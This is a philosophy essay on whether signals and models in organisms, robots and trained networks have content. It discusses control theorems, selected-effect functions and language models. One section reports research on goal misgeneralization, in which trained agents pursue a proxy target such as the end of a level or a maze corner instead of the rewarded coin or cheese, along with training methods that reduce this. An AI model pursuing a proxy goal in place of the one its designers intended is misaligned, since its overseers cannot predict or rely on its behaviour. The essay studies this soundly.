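Sims says that at this end of the scale, accuracy coincides with a state's contribution to successful adaptation. But suppose the glucose runs out as anticipated and there is no galactose. The yeast gains nothing from preparing, yet its anticipation was correct, just as the robot's reading was true at the dock without power. His example suggests that a better criterion for accuracy is whether the anticipated change happens.

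Even then, a radical enactivist could say that the yeast anticipates nothing and that selection merely favoured cells that reacted early. Sims's scale cannot rule this out, because it is based on the assumption that the simplest cases have content. If they do, the scale shows how the content of a human plan might have developed gradually from something simpler.

Sims would not count the docking robot, even if the engineer programmed it to stay within a safe temperature range. He argues that such a limit protects one part of a machine, whereas in an organism the whole metabolism is at stake. This may explain why the robot has no ends of its own, but it does not explain why a robot's prediction that its charge will run out in ten minutes could not be inaccurate.

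### Can an instruction be wrong?

Another way to avoid falsity is to treat information for an action as an instruction. The robot's left reading would then have the directive content "turn left". The motors could fail to carry out this instruction, but it could not be false. Toribio points out that an instruction can also be misguided. If a shopping list names things that can't be found, the fault is in the list, even though the list doesn't describe anything falsely.

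At the heater, the motors carry out the instruction. A jammed wheel that kept the robot going straight would be a different failure. On the directive reading, the fault at the heater must therefore be that the instruction was misguided, and it was misguided because the dock was not on the left. The same fact makes the descriptive half of the signal false on Millikan's theory. A defender of the directive reading can answer that an instruction may depend on a fact without describing it, just as "Take an umbrella" can be poor advice on a dry day without being a false forecast. This is a consistent view of a signal that has only one use.

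Treating the reading as an instruction doesn't suit a radical enactivist, because an instruction also needs a determinate content. The reading could mean "turn left" or "slow the left wheel". On a slippery floor the left wheel may slow down without the robot turning, so the motors would have carried out the second instruction but not the first. A radical enactivist would do better to say that the reading is for turning left as a key is for opening a lock, since a key has a function without being an instruction.

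### What an explanation without truth leaves out

In *Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition*, Schlicht and Starzak (2019) set conditions for explaining behaviour by representations. The explanation should be an empirical hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong. It should specify why a mechanism counts as a representation and how its content becomes determinate, and it should be compared with explanations that don't use representations. They also quote Anthony Chemero's complaint that talk of representations often adds no predictions to those of a dynamical explanation. The complaint holds for each of the robot's runs, since an engineer could predict it from the circuits and the infrared alone.

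Saying only that the robot got no charge in all three runs would leave out the differences between the failures that determine the repairs. The engineer needs to replace a wire after the first, give the dock a more distinctive beacon after the second, and restore the charger's power after the third. But a radical enactivist can explain these differences without mentioning truth. Hutto and Myin accept that correspondences between states of an organism and states of its environment explain the organism's non-accidental success. In the robot's case, the usual correspondence between the reading and the dock was missing in the first run because of a broken wire and in the second because of a heater. In the third, the correspondence held but the charger was dead. The engineer would make the same repairs whether the failures were explained in terms of truth or correspondence.

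Hutto and Myin disagree with Millikan partly about what needs explaining. They want to explain how anything comes to be true or false, and they look for the answer in practices of making claims. Millikan wants to explain why behaviour succeeds, and uses truth to explain it. Mann and Pain worry that the two sides may be describing the same mechanism in different words, though they think the demand for intensionality keeps the dispute from being merely verbal. But if content does not require intensionality, as Mann and Pain also argue, that demand cannot show that the robot's signal lacks content, and the dispute may be merely verbal after all.

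Steps 1 and 2 still stand, as does the weaker version of step 3. The conclusion does not follow, because it needs the stronger version, which remains unproven. To prove that version, a radical enactivist would have to name something that every true or accurate state requires and that a function cannot provide. The best candidate is Haugeland's commitment to independent tests, but the enactivist would still need to show that all accuracy requires this commitment and that functions acquired through learning or culture cannot produce it.

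Defenders of teleosemantics could strengthen their case with systems that use one signal for several tasks. Suppose the robot also cleans the floor, and uses the reading both to avoid bumping into the dock and to direct a second robot there. When the heater sets off the reading, the robot goes to the wrong place to charge, leaves the floor near the heater dirty and sends the second robot to the wrong place. Each task has its own measure of success, but all three depend on where the dock is. This strengthens the user-based case for giving the reading the content "dock" rather than "infrared", and makes it harder to reduce the reading's accuracy to success in any one task. A radical enactivist can still say that there were three failures and that the same correspondence was missing in each, but would then have to explain why that correspondence is not a condition of accuracy.

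## Does successful control require a model of the world?

If every good controller had to contain a model of what it controls, then signals that guide action without describing the world would occur only in poor or narrow controllers. Several theorems seem to show that good control requires a model, but they use "model" in different senses, and most prove only that an observer could work out a model from what the controller does, which leaves open whether the controller uses one. The term "world model" has also become very broad. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among what researchers now call world models.

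### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results is stated in the title of Conant and Ashby's (1970) paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They argued that making a regulator requires building a model, which designers had treated as optional.

Suppose a regulator detects the weather outside a greenhouse and chooses one of three settings. The temperature inside then depends on both:

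| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Open the vents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20°C | 12°C | 8°C |
| Mild | 28°C | 20°C | 14°C |
| Hot | 40°C | 31°C | 20°C |

A regulator is good, in the theorem's sense, if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which here means making the temperature as predictable as possible. The best regulator in this example heats in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and opens the vents in hot weather, so the temperature is always 20°C.

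The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes produces different temperatures in the same weather. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of those temperatures is more common overall, so it was not the best. A best regulator might still choose at random between two settings that have the same effect, such as opening either of two identical vents. Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as unnecessarily complex. Any regulator that remains has exactly one setting *R* for each state *S* of the weather:

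$$R = h(S)$$

They call this mapping a model. The settings correspond to the weather, though possibly in less detail, since several kinds of weather may share a setting.

The theorem therefore does not cover every good regulator, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make a more serious complaint in *General agents contain world models*, which is that the mapping can be constant. If the greenhouse were so well insulated that it always stayed at 20°C by itself, the best regulator would never do anything, and it would still count as a model of the weather. Low entropy is also a poor measure of success, as it was of viability, because a greenhouse that stays at 45°C is just as predictable as one that stays at 20°C.

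Even in the original greenhouse, the "model" is only a covariation between the weather and the regulator's settings, and covariation alone does not give content to the settings. Nothing in the regulator predicts what would happen if the vents opened on a cold day.

### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a more specific result, the internal model principle, for linear control systems. Roughly, if a controller completely removes the effect of a disturbance, and still does so when details of the system change, it must contain a part that reproduces how the disturbance behaves over time.

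Suppose the docking robot should travel at 30 centimetres a second, but a steady slope takes 6 off whatever speed the motors would otherwise produce. If the motor command is *u*, the speed is *u* − 6. A simple controller adds a correction proportional to the error *e*, the amount by which the robot is too slow:

$$u = 30 + Ke \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{6}{1+K}$$

With *K* = 2 the robot stays 2 centimetres a second too slow, and with *K* = 5 it stays 1 too slow. No finite *K* removes the error, because without an error there would be no correction. An integrator solves this by accumulating the error in a quantity *z*:

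$$u = 30 + z, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = ke$$

where *k* is positive. As long as the robot is too slow, *z* grows. It stops growing when it reaches 6, at which point the error is zero and *z* simply keeps its value. A quantity that keeps its value behaves exactly as the steady slope does, and this is the sense in which the integrator models the disturbance. On the deck of a ship in a regular swell, the controller would instead need a part that could oscillate at the frequency of the swell.

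The robot uses this model, since the error comes back if the engineer removes the integrator. But it models only the total loss of speed and not the slope in particular, because a worn motor that slowed the robot by 6 centimetres a second would also bring *z* to 6. When the robot reaches level ground, *z* stays at 6 for a moment and the robot goes too fast. A defender of teleosemantics could say that *z* is then false, and a radical enactivist could say that it has not yet adjusted.

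The principle also does not apply to many good controllers. A robot that is allowed to run 1 centimetre a second too slow needs no integrator. A robot whose engineer has measured the slope and fixed the motor command at 36 does not need one either, although its speed will be wrong as soon as the slope changes.

### The Watt governor

Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the Watt governor regulated the speed of steam engines without representing anything. A spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms with metal balls on the ends. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage then narrows the steam valve, which slows the engine. Van Gelder contrasted the governor with an imaginary device that repeatedly measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve.

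At a steady speed, the angle θ of the arms from the vertical depends on how fast the spindle turns:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\omega^2}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *ω* is the spindle's speed in radians a second. With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is about 48 degrees at 7 radians a second and 59 degrees at 8. While the speed is changing, however, the arms lag behind, so the angle does not match the current speed. Van Gelder thought that "representation" was too crude a word for two quantities that continuously affect each other. In his view, the equations of motion explain the governor without it.

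William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the governor works because the angle of the arms stands in for the speed and the valve uses it that way. The lag does not count against this, since a representation can be inaccurate. The reply fits Millikan's theory well, with the arms as producer and the valve as consumer. But a radical enactivist can accept that the angle corresponds to the speed, and that the valve depends on this correspondence, without accepting that the angle has content, so the example cannot settle whether it does.

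The governor does show that useful control needs very little in the way of a model. Even on Bechtel's reading, the arm angle represents only the current speed, and nothing in the governor predicts how the engine would respond to more steam. But the linkage ties each valve opening to one angle, and so to one steady speed. When a heavier load requires more steam, the engine therefore settles at a lower speed, and the governor has no integrator to remove the error.

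People on both sides of the debate sometimes assume that control and representation go together. Some followers of the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, for example, deny that grasping an object involves either. One answer is that the two seem inseparable only if we model organisms on an engineer's servo-mechanism. The equations of feedback specify how an error changes an output, but not whether the error signal can be accurate or inaccurate. Braking on tau is feedback control that needs no estimate of distance or speed.

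### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. Their theorem applies to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. The observer chooses a *good set*, the combined states of regulator and environment that count as success. The regulator is good if the good set contains a non-empty collection of combined states, called a *regulating set*, that the system never leaves once inside.

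For example, suppose a thermostat controls a room that warms by one degree at each step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat switches the heating on when it reads 19 degrees or less and off when it reads 21 or more. Success means staying between 18 and 22. If the system starts at 19 degrees with the heating on, it cycles through four combined states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. These form a regulating set. The observer can then say that the thermostat "believes" the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heating is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

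These beliefs change as they should. With the heating on, the belief "19 or 20" implies that the next temperature will be 20 or 21. If the thermostat then reads 21, it switches the heating off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", includes the actual temperature. This belief is less precise than it could be, but the definition allows the regulator to discard information. If somebody opens a window and the room falls to 10 degrees, the belief is false.

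The same thermostat could have other beliefs. Adding "on at 18" gives another regulating set without changing the thermostat, and the belief that goes with the heating being on becomes "18, 19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues accept this, and say that the beliefs belong as much to the observer as to the system. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), a related paper by the same four researchers, connects that principle to beliefs of this kind, but only for controllers that fully observe what they control. The newer theorem drops that requirement.

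The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, at the other extreme, but leave open how to measure the difference. They also suggest that one could limit the observer's choice of goal by defining the good set as the states in which the system still exists, as enactivists might. That would give the observer a reason to choose one goal, but it would not show that the resulting beliefs correspond to anything the system uses.

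### Adapting to changed surroundings

More recent theorems concern systems that must do well in many situations. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when somebody alters its environment. They prove that one can reconstruct a causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions. Such a model specifies which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so one can use it to predict the effects of interventions.

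Their method depends on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that the dock is on the left on 80% of days, and that the docking robot has to commit itself to one side before it sets off. A cleaner now moves the dock to the right on a fraction *q* of days chosen at random, and the robot receives the value of *q*. Going left is the better choice as long as

$$0.8(1-q) > 0.5$$

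which holds until *q* reaches 0.375. Someone who sees a perfect robot switch sides at that value can work backwards to the original 80%. With several variables and many mixtures of interventions, the same approach reveals how the variables affect one another, including some that the agent never observes.

The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent must do well under every mixture of *local* interventions, which change the value of a variable without reference to the others.
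- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment.
- The decision must not affect the parts of the environment on which success depends.

The result holds for "almost all" environments, except some finely tuned ones, and the model includes only variables that affect success. If the agent is perfect, the reconstruction is exact. If not, it may miss weak causal links. An agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible result, and when regret is small, the error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to it. Richens and Everitt also tried the reconstruction in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables.

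The third assumption excludes most control, because a robot that steers changes its position and therefore which actions will succeed. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove this restriction. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that affect success by changing the environment.

The example also shows that the reconstruction reveals little about the agent's internal workings. The robot might store the 80% figure and calculate with it, or it might just as well contain a single rule, "go left if *q* is below 0.375", and no record of where the dock usually is. An observer would recover the same 80% in either case.

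### Pursuing many goals

Richens and colleagues consider varied goals instead of changed surroundings. They present their result as a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour requires no other model.

Their agent receives a goal and chooses actions based on what has happened so far. Goals can be sequences, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or choices between sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent's success rate must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible rate for every goal of depth *n* or less.

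An experimenter can recover a probability by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent must choose at the start between "push ten times, with at most *r* successes" and "push ten times, with more than *r*". For *r* = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so a perfect agent chooses "more than". For *r* = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it chooses "at most". The experimenter can infer from the switch at seven out of ten that the probability is about 0.7.

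If *p* is the true probability of a transition and *p̂* is the recovered one, the error satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent with *δ* = 0.1 and the stiff door, the bound allows an error of 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. For an event that happens 1% of the time, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

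An important exception is an agent that only has to reach its goals in the very next step, which can act perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. The theorem also does not apply to the Watt governor or the original docking robot, since neither can take on new goals, and both can work well without a model of this kind.

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*.

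#### Agents that act at random or in the dark

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot fully observe their surroundings, provided that *δ* is below one half. The paper acknowledges a strange consequence for cases where all states look the same to the agent. An agent that is perfect at these goals must still choose correctly between the either-or options, so an observer can still recover the probabilities. But after that first choice, the agent can do no better than wander at random, and it may achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has.

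An agent like this encodes facts about the world in its first choice and then does not use them to find its way. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the hidden states. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, an agent in total darkness does not need to know anything about the underlying world. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the theorem false.

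#### What the tasks require an agent to remember

Competence on average is a more realistic assumption than competence at every goal, and it is enough for the theorems in *What Capable Agents Must Know* by Nayebi (2026). Nayebi treats predictions as bets. If an event has probability *p* and *m* is the distance between *p* and one half, an agent that makes the wrong bet with probability *w* has a regret, as a share of the best possible success rate, of

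$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

For an event with a probability of 0.9, the regret is about 0.89*w*. An agent with a regret of 5% on such bets therefore bets wrongly less than 6% of the time.

Betting well can require memory. Suppose a robot enters a hall from the kitchen or the study, equally often, and the hall looks the same from both doors. The dock is on the left 90% of the time when the robot comes from the kitchen, and on the right 90% of the time when it comes from the study. A robot that cannot remember which door it used will be right only half the time, a regret of 44%. A robot with a much lower regret must have an internal state that depends on which door it used and affects which way it turns.

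This theorem comes closer than the others to showing that an agent uses something inside it. But the robot only has to remember one thing about its past, and a switch that stays where the door left it would be enough. Nayebi separates the claim that some internal structure is necessary from the claim that an observer can recover it. An agent that always bets on the more likely outcome makes the same bet whether an event's probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so an experimenter can't tell the probability from its bets. To find out, the experimenter has to offer a choice between a bet on the event and lotteries with known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 5 percentage points.

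Nayebi also emphasises that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. What a controller must contain therefore depends on the tasks it has to perform well.

### Recoverable models and used models

Imagine two robots in a house with ten rooms. One stores a plan of the doors and works out a route whenever somebody sends it to a room. The other stores a table that gives the first door to take for each of the 90 pairs of starting room and destination. An engineer computed the table from the plan, so the robots always take the same routes. Any method that uses only their choices must recover the same model from both, but only the first robot consults a plan.

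Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They make no claim about what the agent knows.

An engineer can tell the robots apart by changing what is stored inside them. Deleting one door from the first robot's plan makes it find a new route for every journey that used that door. In the other robot's table, the engineer would have to change the entry for each of those journeys separately. A system uses a model, in this sense, if one part of it guides many different actions and changing that part changes all of them in the appropriate way.

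Researchers have done something similar with a neural network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. According to Richens and Everitt, the network had developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training. This is much better evidence that a system uses a representation than recovering one from its behaviour alone. However, the Othello representation covers only the current state of the board, and Richens and colleagues reserve "world model" for something that predicts how states change. They also warn that such tests risk circularity if one assumes from the start that the system will respond consistently to the alteration. That risk seems small when the experiment itself finds the consistent response.

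The size of the table is another reason to expect very general agents to use a model of their environment. Ninety entries are easy to store, but Cifuentes notes that the number of goals in the original theorem grows doubly exponentially with their depth. No physical system could store a separate answer for each. A system that handles many such goals must therefore produce its answers from something more compact, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. This practical argument does not rule out a collection of shortcuts that works well on the goals the system actually meets.

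Radical enactivists can accept all this too. Hutto and Myin hold that neural activity corresponds to the world and guides behaviour without representing anything, and they could say the same of the first robot's plan. So even proof that good control requires a *used* model would not refute them unless using a correspondence is enough to give it accuracy conditions.

### Maps, predictions and functions

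Predictive processing, a theory of the brain, gives a more developed account of how a model that a system uses could have content. On this theory, the brain contains a hierarchy of models. Each level sends predictions to the level below and receives *prediction errors*, the differences between what it predicted and what happened. The brain can reduce these errors by changing its models, which is how the theory explains perception, or by acting so that the predictions come true.

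*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) begins with Paweł Gładziejewski's account of these models, which compares them with maps. A map represents a place, guides its user's actions and lets the user detect mistakes. It is also detachable, so someone can use it to plan a walk before setting out. A map resembles a place in its spatial layout, whereas a model in the brain is supposed to resemble the world in its causal and probabilistic structure.

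A rat that has learned to press a lever for food illustrates three ways a model can resemble the world. The rat's models link the lever with the sights and sensations that levers tend to produce. The way one model affects another matches the way pressing the lever brings food. The models' prior probabilities reflect how often the rat comes across working levers rather than things that only look like them.

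Resemblance goes further than recoverability because it concerns structures inside the system, and guidance also requires the system to use those structures. But resemblance alone doesn't determine what a structure represents. The robot's plan of ten rooms resembles every house with the same arrangement of doors, but it represents only the house in which the robot works. On a theory like Millikan's, the plan's function picks out that house because the robot's successes depend on how the plan matches it.

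Pain and Mann keep resemblance as the theory of what the models represent, but apply Millikan's teleosemantic account of senders and receivers to the signals that pass between them. A prediction represents a state of the outside world, and a prediction error represents the discrepancy between the prediction and that state. If an experimenter disconnects the rat's lever, the prediction that food is coming is false. The error signal that follows is true, and it helps the rat correct its model. If noise in a nerve produced an error signal when food had arrived as predicted, the error signal would be false. This account locates particular mistakes in particular signals, which an observer could not do just by recovering a model from the rat's choices.

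Whether these signals represent anything in the outside world is debatable. In a predictive hierarchy, each level above the lowest predicts the state of the level below it, so a prediction might represent only that state. Rosa Cao makes a similar point about nerve cells. She concludes that what a cell represents to the cell receiving its signal would be something like "I'm active!" and that richer content appears only when one considers the whole organism. Hutto and Myin accept her conclusion about single cells and extend it to all neural activity, but they deny even the minimal content that she allows.

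A defender of Pain and Mann can give Millikan's usual answer, that the receiving level's responses were useful because they helped the rat get food, and getting food depended on the lever and not just on other parts of the brain. As with a robot's reading that serves several tasks, this answer is stronger if the same link between lever and food guides several activities, such as pressing the lever and giving up when it stops working.

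## Can artificial systems acquire functions and ends of their own?

On a theory like Millikan's, a model that a machine uses has content only if the machine's parts have functions. Those functions could come from a designer, training, artificial evolution or the machine's own self-maintenance. A machine can have parts with functions without having ends of its own. For example, a thermostat's sensor may have the function of detecting temperature, even though the thermostat does not benefit from a warm room.

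### Derived functions

Millikan uses the chameleon, whose colour changes she treats as camouflage, to show how a new item can derive a function from whatever produced it. Selection favoured the mechanism that changes the skin because it made earlier chameleons' skin match whatever they were sitting on. The mechanism therefore has a relational function, which is to make the skin match the surface underneath. When a chameleon sits on a patterned carpet, the mechanism has the function of producing that pattern. The pattern it produces has the derived function of hiding the animal there, even if no chameleon has ever had that pattern before. If the mechanism misfires and turns the skin plain green, the green skin still has the function of hiding the animal on the carpet, but cannot perform it.

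The docking robot can get functions in the same way, through the engineer's evolved capacity to form and carry out intentions. The intention to build a circuit that finds the dock derives its function from that capacity, and the circuit derives its function from the intention.

Being derived does not seem to make a function less real. A derived function distinguishes working from failing and helps explain why the thing exists. Nobody's distant ancestors thought about infrared beacons, so on Millikan's theory the engineer's beliefs about beacons depend on derived functions too. If those functions were unreal, neither the engineer's beliefs nor the robot's signals would have content.

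The chameleon's pattern serves the chameleon by protecting it, whereas the robot's circuit serves the engineer by saving a trip across the room. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, makes a similar point about robots that develop shared words by interacting with one another. Their designer, Luc Steels, claimed to have solved the problem of how symbols get their meaning. Müller asks for whom the robots' "communicative success" is a success, since it comes from settings that the programmers chose. He thinks meaning requires more than goals, because plants have goals without meaning anything, but that it does require them. A defender of derived functions can agree that the programmers decide what counts as success and still hold that the robots' signals are true or false by that standard.

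Copying can turn a derived function into a direct one. If a company manufactures the docking robot because it docks reliably, and drops a rival design that does not, then after a few rounds the circuit in a new robot exists because earlier circuits of its type brought robots to their docks. On Millikan's theory, the circuit then has its function in the same way a heart does, and would keep it even if everybody at the company forgot what the circuit was for. The circuit still serves the customers, however, just as the high milk yields that breeders have selected for in cows serve the farmer. The cow also has ends of its own, but these do not come from the breeder's selection.

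### Does training select anything?

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a program called SmartCredit that gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550. It began as a general-purpose neural network, made of many simple units whose connections have adjustable weights. Its programmers fed it millions of old cases and compared each output with the score a human assessor had given. The program then adjusted its weights to reduce the difference. With other training data, the same network might have learned to estimate people's political affiliation. Its training history is therefore an obvious place to look for what makes 550 a credit score, and Cappelen and Dever hypothesize that such a system ascribes a property to somebody in virtue of its functions.

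Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare training with natural selection. Training retains arrangements of weights that reduce the *loss*, a measure of error, much as natural selection retains traits that improve fitness. They conclude that an arrangement's function is its part in reducing the loss. They see an important difference in that mutations are random, while training moves the weights toward lower loss. They consider this irrelevant because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

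A more serious difference is that the usual training method, gradient descent, has no competing variants to choose from. It changes each weight *w* in proportion to the slope of the loss *L*:

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - \eta\,\frac{dL}{dw}$$

where *η* sets the size of the step. If the loss is (*w* − 3)² and *η* is 0.25, a weight that starts at 1 moves to 2, then to 2.5, then to 2.75. No network with a weight of 4 competed with this one and lost. Cappelen and Dever describe the program as checking whether small changes *would have* improved its score, so the rivals are only hypothetical. On a selected-effects account, by contrast, something has a function because earlier items of its kind did better than actual alternatives.

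One could reply that the weight stays near 3 because of what it does there. But a weight with no effect on the output also stays where it is, because the slope of the loss with respect to it is zero. To tell whether training retains a weight for its effects or merely leaves it alone, we have to ask whether the weight would have moved if its effect had been worse. Only the useful weight would have moved. This test is similar to Garson's differential retention, except that Garson requires an actual population.

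Another reply is that functions do not require selection. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that on some prominent theories, including Nicholas Shea's, learning alone can establish them. If so, the lack of variants shows only that gradient descent is not a form of natural selection.

The objection also does not apply equally to every kind of training. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes a method behind the language model DeepSeek-R1, in which the model writes several chains of reasoning and training rewards each according to how well it compares with the others. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 point while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. In the simplest version, the correct answer then gets a credit of +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. Training makes answers like the correct one more probable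 and the alternatives less probable. Here the variants really occurred, and one became more common because of its result. This closely resembles how an animal tries several actions and learns to pull the lever that brings food.

### Evolved controllers

Artificial evolution has actual variants that reproduce. In the mid-1990s, Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved neural networks to control a small wheeled robot. Its simulated battery recharged whenever the robot entered a corner marked by a lamp. They chose which networks to copy using a score based on moving fast and keeping away from walls. Charging was not part of the score, but a robot with a flat battery could not earn any more points. After a couple of hundred generations, the best robots explored the arena and returned to the corner shortly before their charge ran out.

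Returning to the charger therefore has a selected-effect function in these robots, because earlier networks that did so were copied more often. This function differs from what the score measured, just as an organ's function is usually more specific than reproduction. However, charging mattered only because it let the robots earn points, and the experimenters decided what earned points.

Around 1990, Thomas Ray built Tierra, a computer world without a programmer-defined fitness score. Short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites soon evolved that lacked copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. On a selected-effects account, those instructions have functions for the same reason a bacterium's enzymes do. A defender of the autonomy view would still deny that the programs have ends, because the computer keeps each program's code intact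 whatever the program does.

### The coin at the end of the level

A history of training or selection may leave it unclear what the resulting behaviour is directed at. In the standard example, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps from left to right. They rewarded the agent for touching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully.

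During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level always coincided, as flies and small dark moving things do in the habitat Fodor imagined. The function of the agent's behaviour can still be determinate, because only the coin triggered the reward. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* touching the coin and only selection *of* running to the end. On a user-based theory like Millikan's, getting the coin is therefore a good candidate for the function of the behaviour, and an agent that runs past the coin has failed.

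The agent, however, tends to reach the end of the level despite obstacles, so an account that identifies goals by end-directed behaviour would call that its goal. Training can thus give a system the function of achieving one thing while making it pursue another. A designer who wants to predict what the agent will do needs to know what it pursues, and the history of rewards alone does not reveal this.

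Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent failed much less often when they moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined the network of a related agent, a simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers identified eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly control where the mouse went by altering them. The mouse therefore had more than one target, and which one it pursued depended on the maze.

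In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues examined which training objectives allow such failures. If the coin is elsewhere in only 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the end still succeeds in 99% of them, so training that maximises the average score puts little pressure on it to change. They compared this with training that minimises the agent's largest regret on any level, where regret is its shortfall from the best possible score. An agent that misses the coin has the largest possible regret on that level. In experiments with simple grid worlds, methods that seek out high-regret levels were more robust, though not perfect. Two possible targets are easier to tell apart when training includes cases that separate them and the agent changes when it fails in those cases.

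### Text or the world

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the words mean. They compared such a system to an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate either correspondent, but has never seen the objects the messages mention, such as coconuts.

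Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some language models can represent coconuts. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises their argument, internal states represent a thing only if they stand in suitable causal and informational relations to it and their history has given them the function of carrying that information. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, and can think about it only because of what others have said or written. A language model is connected to coconuts in the same way, through what people have written about them.

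The second condition is harder, because the function of predicting text seems to concern only text. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, asks us to imagine a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. Such a model would probably predict that language very well. Patrick Butlin reached a similar conclusion in 2021, though Grindrod notes that Butlin has since changed his position.

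A small calculation supports their doubt. Suppose that 90% of the training sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 10% with "Sydney". A model that gives the two words those same probabilities has an average loss of 0.47 bits. A more truthful model that gives "Canberra" 99% and "Sydney" 1% does worse:

$$-0.9\log_2 0.99 - 0.1\log_2 0.01 \approx 0.013 + 0.664 = 0.68 \text{ bits}$$

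Training on text would therefore push the truthful model towards repeating the mistake as often as people make it.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text. A model predicts a physics textbook better if it has some grasp of physics. Similarly, a model that kept track of the real capital, and of which writers tend to get it wrong, could predict the text of both the atlas and the careless traveller. Training could then give an inner state the function of tracking the capital, even though the output's function is still to match the text. Grindrod's artificial language does not rule this out, because it shows only that prediction can succeed when there is no world to track.

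To show that a model tracks the world, researchers have to find a pattern inside it that resembles the world, and show that the pattern affects the output and that the resemblance explains why the model succeeds. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) warns that a model's states may resemble the relations between colours merely because the use of colour words does. There is some evidence that such patterns affect the output. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that certain models answer questions about capitals by adding a particular vector, or list of numbers, to their internal state. Adding the vector taken from the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" could also turn "China" into "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, though.

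Whether the match explains success depends on the model's task. In the paper's example, Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. The paper uses training history to decide between these descriptions. In the first stage of training, only the next token affects the weights, so a false but popular answer counts as a success.

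#### Training for truth and for results

Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward for further training. The instructions for ranking often include truthfulness as a criterion. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the function of producing true statements about the world. On this view, a model that produces a false statement misrepresents the world, however well it has predicted the text.

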